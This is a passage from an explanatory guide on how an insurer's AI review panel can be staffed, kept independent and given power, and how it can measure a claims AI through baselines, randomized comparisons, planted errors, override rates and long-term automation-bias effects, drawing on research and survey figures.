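The simplest argument for a panel is mathematical, and the French philosopher Condorcet made a version of it in 1785. Suppose three members each judge a use case correctly 80% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated. The majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896

If each panel member is right 80% of the time and they make mistakes independently, the majority is right 89.6% of the time with three members and 94.2% with five. But if all three members always make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 80% of the time. If they think alike on half the cases and independently on the rest, it is right 84.8% of the time. Three claims managers with the same training and bonus scheme may add little to one claims manager. People from different jobs are less likely to overlook the same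 thing.

The formula assumes that everyone is equally good at answering the question, which isn't true of a panel of specialists. Suppose a security engineer has an 80% chance of noticing that a forged invoice can fool the AI, and two colleagues have a 20% chance each. If the panel acts only when at least two of the three notice, it catches the problem about 30% of the time, compared with 80% if it acts whenever the engineer notices.

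Giving every panel member a veto can block too many sound use cases. If each of nine members wrongly objects to 5% of them, independently of the others, the panel blocks 37%. A reasonable compromise is to let any member demand a written answer to a specific concern before launch, without giving every member a permanent veto.

Research on ordinary work teams gives some support for choosing panel members with different expertise. Horwitz and Horwitz (2007) pooled earlier studies in *The Effects of Team Diversity on Team Outcomes* and found that teams with more varied job-related backgrounds, such as expertise and education, tended to perform better, while demographic variety had no significant relationship with performance. This doesn't settle who should speak for customers, because that member's role is to supply knowledge and challenge the insurer's priorities, and a measure of team performance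 may not capture those contributions.

### Facts that only one member knows

A mixed panel is useful only if its members share what they know, and groups are often bad at this. In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (1985), the psychologists Stasser and Titus had groups of four students choose among three candidates for student president. When every member had all the information, 83% of groups chose the best candidate. In other groups, each member saw only some of that candidate's strengths, although the group together had all the information. Only 18% of those groups chose the best candidate.

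Later experiments support the finding. Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) combined 65 studies in *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* and found that groups whose information was divided among members were eight times less likely to find the best answer than groups whose members all had the full information.

Part of the reason is chance. If each of four members has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact all four know comes up 76% of the time, and a fact only one knows comes up 30%. People also tend to judge new facts by whether they fit the choice they already prefer.

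At the insurer, the engineer may know that the AI checks storm claims against the nearest weather station. The senior assessor may know that one mountain district's station is in a sheltered valley. Neither fact is alarming by itself, but together they mean the AI will refuse valid claims from that district.

If members write down their judgments before the discussion, both facts are more likely to come up, and the panel has a record of what each member thought before hearing the others. But circulating everyone's verdict at the start can backfire. In *Knowing Others' Preferences Degrades the Quality of Group Decisions* (2010), Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt found that people who learned the others' preferences first paid less attention to the information the group then exchanged.

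The insurer's chair could therefore ask each member for a page two days before the meeting. It would cover what they know that others may not, what could go wrong, and their provisional verdict. The chair would circulate the facts and concerns but hold back the verdicts until the panel had discussed the rest. The most senior person should speak last. No experiment cited here tested this exact procedure on an AI review panel, but it takes little effort.

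Canada's rules preserve disagreement only at the highest level, where experts must produce at least two independent reports. At levels 2 and 3, several reviewers write a single report, so editing could remove a concern that only one of them raised.

### Independence and the power to stop

Someone who designed a system, sells it or will get a bonus for launching it shouldn't judge whether it is safe. The Government of Canada also counts payment for the review and professional or personal relationships as possible conflicts. It advises departments to choose outside reviewers, to pay the reviewer's institution where possible, and to be wary of two departments reviewing each other's work. But the department still selects its own reviewer, and a reviewer who wants more work may hesitate to be harsh. An insurer could reduce this problem by having its board's audit committee choose and pay the panel's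 outside members.

Under the US arrangement, a chief AI officer has conflicting duties to promote the use of AI, oversee compliance with the safeguards and decide on requests to waive them. A waiver requires a written finding that a safeguard would increase risk overall or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The agency must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and publish a summary, which is a useful check but comes after the decision.

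Langevin (2026) notes in *Who Governs Government AI?* that the 2024 rules gave independent review to the chief AI officer or an advisory board, while the current rules allow any uninvolved reviewer within the agency. This could be an improvement if the reviewer has no stake in adoption, but the reviewer could also be a junior employee commenting on a project their boss wants.

An independent panel is of little use if it has no power over the decision. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control by giving people responsibility without the means to prevent harm. In 2022 the outside ethics board of Axon, which makes Tasers, voted 8 to 4 against a police trial of Taser-armed drones. A few weeks later the company announced plans to develop such drones to stop school shootings. Axon paused the project only after nine board members publicly resigned.

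As written, OMB's rules are firmer, since an agency must safely stop using high-impact AI that doesn't meet the minimum safeguards, unless it has a waiver. The insurer could make the panel's approval a condition of launch and let the chair suspend a live system the same day. To overrule the panel, the chief executive would have to sign a written explanation for the company's board. The signature would show who made the decision, though it wouldn't prevent a bad one.

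### Delay and cover

People usually complain that panels slow work down. Nine people spending four hours each on a use case take up only 36 hours of staff time, so the wait usually matters more. If a review takes eight weeks and the AI would have saved 5,000 euros a week, the delay costs 40,000 euros. Without the review, a fault that wrongly refuses five claims a week at 4,000 euros each would cost customers 520,000 euros in half a year. On these figures, the review is worthwhile if it prevents such a fault in more than one use case in 13. A tool that only extracts invoice numbers couldn't do that much damage, and one reviewer could clear it in a few days.

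The US rules exempt a pilot from the minimum safeguards if it is small and short, the chief AI officer certifies it, people can opt out when possible, and the agency applies the safeguards where practicable. Langevin expects agencies to use this discretion unevenly, because some have experienced staff and others are still working out their procedures. Pilots are a sensible way to learn about a system, but an insurer should give each one an end date so that it can't become permanent without a full review.

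A panel can also make a bad system seem acceptable, as Green argued about human oversight in general. This is most likely when the panel meets after the company has signed the contract, sees only the supplier's tests or has no power to refuse a use case. Publishing how many use cases the panel approved, changed and refused would help outsiders judge it. A low refusal rate doesn't prove that the panel approves proposals without scrutiny, because teams that expect hard questions may fix or withdraw weak proposals beforehand. The insurer could check whether this happens by keeping each team's first proposal and recording what changed before approval, and why.

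## How should the panel measure what a use case does?

A review panel should compare how people with the AI, people without it, and the AI alone perform on the same cases, and keep measuring for months after launch. It should choose its measures before it sees any results, because the same system can look very successful on one measure and not worth the money on another.

For the insurer's claims AI, this takes seven steps:

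1. Write down the intended benefit and the feared harm. The insurer hopes to pay valid claims sooner, and fears refusing some of them.
2. Choose outcomes that would reveal either one.
3. Record the baseline, meaning how claims turn out before anyone uses the AI.
4. Test the assessors, the AI and the two together.
5. Release the AI in stages, first running it without showing anyone its output, then giving it to a few assessors.
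6. Watch the outcomes, including slow ones such as appeals.
7. Decide again after each change of model, because the earlier results describe a different system.

The first step is to set a goal that the use case could fail to meet, such as "pay valid claims four days sooner, without wrongly refusing more of them than now". It is easy to set one too vague to test, such as "improve efficiency".

### Choosing what to count

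Software development clearly shows how much the choice of outcome matters. Demirer, Musolff and Yang studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026). They matched each developer who adopted an AI coding tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, because many current developers who appear not to use AI may use it privately. The first four rows of the table give the combined effect of three generations of tools. The last row comes from separate data on app stores.

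| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times as many |
| Saved code changes | +180% |
| Projects worked on | +50% |
| Software releases | +30% |
| Use of new apps in their first three months | Flat or falling |

A panel would see a large benefit if it counted code changes, but none if it counted the use of new apps. Demirer and colleagues think the gains shrink because people still have to review, test and publish what the AI writes. In the model that best fits their figures for the earliest tools, unlimited free code would raise output at the next stage by only about 59%.

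The extra software may have had value even though usage stayed flat. New iPhone apps rose from at most about 50,000 a month in early 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026, and the share with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from 79% to 86% during 2025. The new apps may be poor, or people may not have found them yet. The study also leaves out software that companies write for their own use. The developers chose when to adopt the tools, so some of the rise in activity may come from people who were about to start a busy project anyway.

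The insurer's equivalent of lines of code is the number of recommendations per hour, but customers care about how long they wait for their money. If the AI cuts the assessor's part from five days to one, but the customer still waits ten days for a plumber's report, the total wait falls from 15 days to 11. That is a 27% reduction, although the assessor's part takes 80% less time.

### Outcomes that panels often leave out

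Appeals data, which the insurer already has, is an incomplete measure of wrongful refusals because most people never appeal. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) covers privately run plans in Medicare, the US public health insurance mainly for older people. In 2024 these insurers wholly or partly refused 4.1 million requests to approve treatment in advance. Patients and their doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals, and the insurers reversed 80.7% of the appealed refusals, at least in part.

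The insurers therefore reversed about 9% of all refusals. The share that were wrong is roughly 9% if every unappealed refusal was right, and 81% if unappealed refusals were wrong as often as appealed ones. Even the lower figure may be too high, because some reversals happen only when a doctor sends in a missing document. The data also don't separate refusals that involved AI from the rest.

A rising reversal rate is just as ambiguous, because reversals can come from bad refusals or from a good appeals process. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) gives reversal rates for large insurers in 2025 of 67% in Medicare Advantage and 43% in plans sold on the federal insurance marketplace. In Medicare Advantage, a refusal that the insurer upholds goes automatically to an independent reviewer, which may make the insurer check more carefully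 at the first appeal. Insurers may publish percentages without counts, so a rate of 0% could mean that nobody appealed. The panel should record the number of refusals, appeals and reversals, and have senior assessors re-decide a random sample of refusals that nobody appealed.

The panel should also compare results by group. If the AI refuses 20% of claims in one district and 10% in another, about 200 claims from each would usually be enough to detect the difference. Detecting a difference between 12% and 10% takes about 3,800 from each, so a small insurer may need months of data. The panel can use a difference to decide which files to open, but it isn't proof of unfairness, since one district may have had more uninsured kinds of damage.

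Staff skill and reviewing time are easy to forget because they don't appear in the claims data. Reviewing time should include time spent on overrides and appeals, since an AI that saves 60 hours of assessment but adds 50 hours of checking saves only 10 hours overall.

The harm to people who were wrongly refused is the hardest to measure. If the insurer reverses a refusal after six weeks, the final figures show a correct decision, but the customer may have borrowed money or lived under a leaking roof in the meantime. The panel would learn more about this harm by phoning 20 such customers than by looking at a dashboard.

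### Comparing the person, the AI and the two together

The insurer has to measure the baseline before assessors start using the AI, because assessors who have used it for a year can't show how they would have decided without it. The insurer should also ask whether any assessors already use a chatbot at work, since that would hide part of the AI's effect.

For the test, the insurer can take a set of old claims and give each one to two randomly chosen assessors, only one of whom sees the AI's recommendation. The recommendation itself is the third result. Senior assessors then decide the right answer for each claim without seeing any of the three results.

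Without results for assessors alone, the insurer can't tell whether the AI helps them. Without results for the AI alone, it can't tell whether the assessors improve on the AI, so it may pay for 167 hours of review a week that make decisions worse. Without results for the two together, it has to guess how assessors will use the AI's advice. Few people would have guessed that the radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study would gain nothing from such advice on average.

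Courts can rarely let an AI decide real cases alone, but they can still learn something about how well it would do. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed a trial of about 1,900 bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin. In a random half of the hearings, the judge received a recommendation, based on a risk score, about whether to require cash bail. The recommendations did not significantly change how often the judge was wrong. The score alone would have done worse than the judge at predicting missed court dates and violent crime, and it tended to recommend cash bail for too many people who would have stayed out of trouble. A language model would also have done worse than the judge, but that result dates from 2024.

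Ben-Michael and colleagues faced the selective labels problem, in which a decision determines whether anyone finds out if it was right. If a judge requires bail, nobody learns how the person would have behaved without it. An insurer that audits only the claims it pays never learns which refused claims were valid. Random assignment solves part of this problem.

Suppose the insurer randomly splits 2,000 claims into two equal groups. Assessors see the AI's advice for only one group, and the insurer later audits every claim it paid.

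| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Paid, valid | 840 | 870 |
| Paid, invalid | 40 | 30 |
| Refused | 120 | 100 |

Because the split was random, each group should contain about the same number of valid claims, V. The assessors wrongly refused V − 840 claims without the AI and V − 870 with it. Apart from chance differences between the groups, the AI therefore prevented 30 wrongful refusals and 10 wrongful payments, whatever the value of V.

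This method gives only a range for how well the AI would do alone, because the AI would have paid some claims that the assessors refused, and nobody audited those claims. In the bail trial, the range was narrow enough to show that the score did worse than the judge on two of the outcomes. An insurer can narrow the range more than a court can, because its senior assessors can re-decide a sample of the refused claims.

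### How many claims to check

The number of claims to check depends on the rate the panel wants to estimate and the margin of error it will accept. For 95% confidence, the usual formula is

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ m²

where p is the expected rate and m is the margin. If the insurer expects the AI to get 5% of claims wrong and wants to know the rate to within 2 percentage points, senior assessors must independently re-decide about 456 claims. With two assessors per claim and five minutes each, that takes 76 hours.

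To estimate a catch rate of 40% to within 10 percentage points, the insurer needs about 93 of the AI's errors. It would have to re-decide about 1,860 ordinary claims to find that many. Planting 93 errors takes much less time, adding less than eight hours of review.

The formula assumes a random sample in which errors are unrelated. If one storm produced 100 of the 456 claims, and the AI misread the same policy clause in all of them, the panel would learn little more from those 100 claims than from one.

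A sample of 456 is also too small to show whether review helps. If a reviewer corrects 40% of the AI's errors but changes 1% of its right answers to wrong ones, the error rate falls only from 5% to 3.95%. The insurer would need about 2,100 claims to have an 80% chance of detecting that improvement.

Senior assessors can check that many in less time by re-deciding only the overrides, because review changes a decision only when the reviewer overrides the AI. In a week of 2,000 claims, this reviewer would make 59 overrides, of which 40 correct an error and 19 introduce one. Two senior assessors could check them in about ten hours, ideally without knowing which answer came from the AI, and find that review had removed a net 21 errors. This check would not reveal the 60 errors that the reviewer missed, so the insurer also needs planted errors.

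### Why the override rate proves so little

Many organisations count overrides because the software records them automatically, but the count alone can't show whether review works. In each row of this table, the reviewer overrides 40 of 2,000 claims, or 2%.

| | AI's errors | Caught | Added | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good AI, alert reviewer | 40 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Poor AI, inattentive reviewer | 200 | 40 | 0 | 160 |
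| Poor AI, reviewer who overrides at random | 200 | 4 | 36 | 232 |

An override rate of zero is no clearer, since the AI may be making no mistakes or the reviewer may not be checking its decisions. A high rate isn't necessarily bad. The Dane County judge went against the score's recommendation in about a quarter of the cases where the judge had seen the score, and was still more accurate than the score.

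Changes in the override rate are more useful than the rate itself. If overrides halve within a month and neither the model nor the mix of claims has changed, reviewers may have stopped checking. The panel should then plant some errors to see whether reviewers catch them.

### Measuring over repeated use

A one-day test can't show how assessors will use the AI after three months. By then they may rely on it too much, ignore it, or have learned when it tends to be wrong. Most research has the same weakness. In Wang and Baiocchi's review of 274 trials, only 68 took place in real working conditions. People typically made 28 decisions each, which is less than half a day's work for an assessor who handles 60 files a day.

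In their July 2026 paper, Wang and Baiocchi separate four effects of AI assistance. Suppose the insurer measures its assessors' accuracy in week 12:

| Assessors | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Have never had the AI | 80% |
| Get the AI for the first time that week | 88% |
| Have had the AI since week 1 | 85% |
| Had the AI until week 11, then lost it | 77% |

The immediate effect is a gain of 8 points (88 − 80). The habituation effect, which comes from repeated use, is a loss of 3 points (85 − 88). They add up to the global effect, a gain of 5 points, which is what the insurer gets if everyone keeps using the AI. The skilling effect is a loss of 3 points (77 − 80), because assessors who got used to the AI now do worse without it than colleagues who never had it.

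After a one-day test, the insurer would have expected a benefit of 8 points. A trial that only compared permanent users with people who never had the AI would give the right total, but it wouldn't show that the benefit was fading or that skills had declined. Wang and Baiocchi point out that a fading benefit can come from too much trust or too little, so they recommend interviewing people as well. If the AI is harmful at first and helps later, they suggest realistic training before anyone uses it on actual cases.

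To measure all four effects, they would randomly assign some people to have the AI throughout and others never to have it. The rest would start or stop using it at different times. This fits a staged release quite well, since the insurer has to train its assessors in batches anyway.

A simpler trial shows every assessor the AI's advice on a random half of their claims, but this gives them only half the usual exposure to it. Suppose the AI is right 90% of the time on yes-or-no decisions, and constant use eventually makes assessors 20 percentage points more likely to follow it. In Wang and Baiocchi's model of growing automation bias, the simpler trial would eventually understate the gain in accuracy by 8 percentage points. Accuracy rises in this example because the AI is usually right, even though the assessors catch fewer of its errors.

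In the simulations of automation bias, the better design estimated the overall effect more accurately than the simpler trial only when it included at least about 175 decision-makers. When repeated use had half as strong an effect, it needed more than 800. The design also assumes that the AI doesn't change during the trial and that colleagues don't influence each other.

An insurer with seven assessors can't run such a trial alone. It could run one jointly with other insurers, or have its assessors decide 50 random claims a week without the AI and compare their accuracy with the baseline. The second option is much weaker, because new staff or an unusual storm season could also explain a change, but it would reveal a large loss of skill.

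### Rules for launching, restricting and stopping

The panel should set its limits before the test, while nobody knows which side of them the results will fall on. Afterwards, people who want the project will find reasons why a bad result doesn't count. The insurer might adopt these rules:

| Decision | Rule |
|---|---|
| Launch with a few assessors | In the test, errors cost less in total with the AI than without it, at 4,000 euros per wrongful refusal and 500 per overpayment |
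| Extend to all assessors | After 12 weeks, valid claims take at least three days less to pay, and wrongful refusals haven't increased |
| Restrict | Assessors catch fewer than 28 of 93 planted errors, or wrongful refusals are twice as common in one district as elsewhere |
| Stop the same day | The AI is refusing valid claims because of a fault that reviewers aren't catching |

The insurer could restrict the AI by having assessors decide the affected claims without seeing its recommendation. A team that truly catches 40% of errors would catch fewer than 28 of the planted errors only about 2% of the time, so this rule would seldom penalise a good team by chance.

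Frequent checks make false alarms more likely. If each weekly check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, there is a 74% chance of at least one in half a year. The panel can therefore restrict the AI after one bad result, since a restriction is easy to undo, and take a second sample before it withdraws the AI permanently. It shouldn't wait for a second sample while a known fault is harming customers.

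If the owner doesn't supply the figures by the agreed date, the use case should go back to the previous stage. Each time the model changes, the insurer should repeat the test on the old claims and add new ones, in case the supplier has tuned the model to the old set.

### A one-page record

Gaube and colleagues offer a template that describes the task and its oversight separately, with the people, technology and organisation involved in each. The panel also needs a record of what it measured and decided. One page is enough:

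| Entry | What to write |
|---|---|
| Use case | What the AI does, for whom, and the model version |
| Responsibility | The owner, the reviewers, and who can stop the system |
| Intended benefit | One measurable result, such as payment in 11 days instead of 15 |
| Feared harm | Who could lose out, how, and how badly |
| Baseline | The same outcomes before launch, with dates |
| Test | Accuracy of people alone, the AI alone and both together, with the number of cases and margin of error |
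| Reviewers | Catch rate, false override rate, hours spent, and accuracy without the AI |
| People affected | Counts of refusals, appeals and reversals, results by group, and losses from wrongful refusals |
| Limits | The rules for launching, restricting and stopping, with the date the panel agreed them |
| Decision | What the panel decided, who disagreed and why |
| Next review | A date, or the next change of model if that comes first |

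### How many organisations measure any of this?

Most US hospitals that use predictive AI say they evaluate it, but many don't do so for every model. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports a national survey that about half of the hospitals answered. Among those using predictive AI in 2024, 82% had evaluated at least some models for accuracy, 74% had evaluated some for bias, and 79% had evaluated or monitored some after launch. For all or most models, the shares were 71% for accuracy, 57% for bias and 58% after launch. The figure for bias had risen from 44% a year earlier. Between 15% and 21% of hospitals answered "don't know" to each question, which is worrying because the survey went to the person who knew most about the hospital's IT.

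Health insurers gave similar answers to regulators from 16 US states. *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* (Humphreys, 2025) summarises responses from 93 companies. Of the 84 that answered most of the questions on testing, 69 documented their models' accuracy, 63 tested outcomes for bias and 59 audited their models. Some of the others may only have been planning to use AI. The companies were reporting on themselves to their own regulators, so the true figures could be lower. The regulators' earlier survey of home insurers didn't focus on testing, so it has no comparable figures for companies like the invented one.

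Both surveys concentrate on the models. Neither summary reports how many organisations measure the share of AI errors that their reviewers catch.
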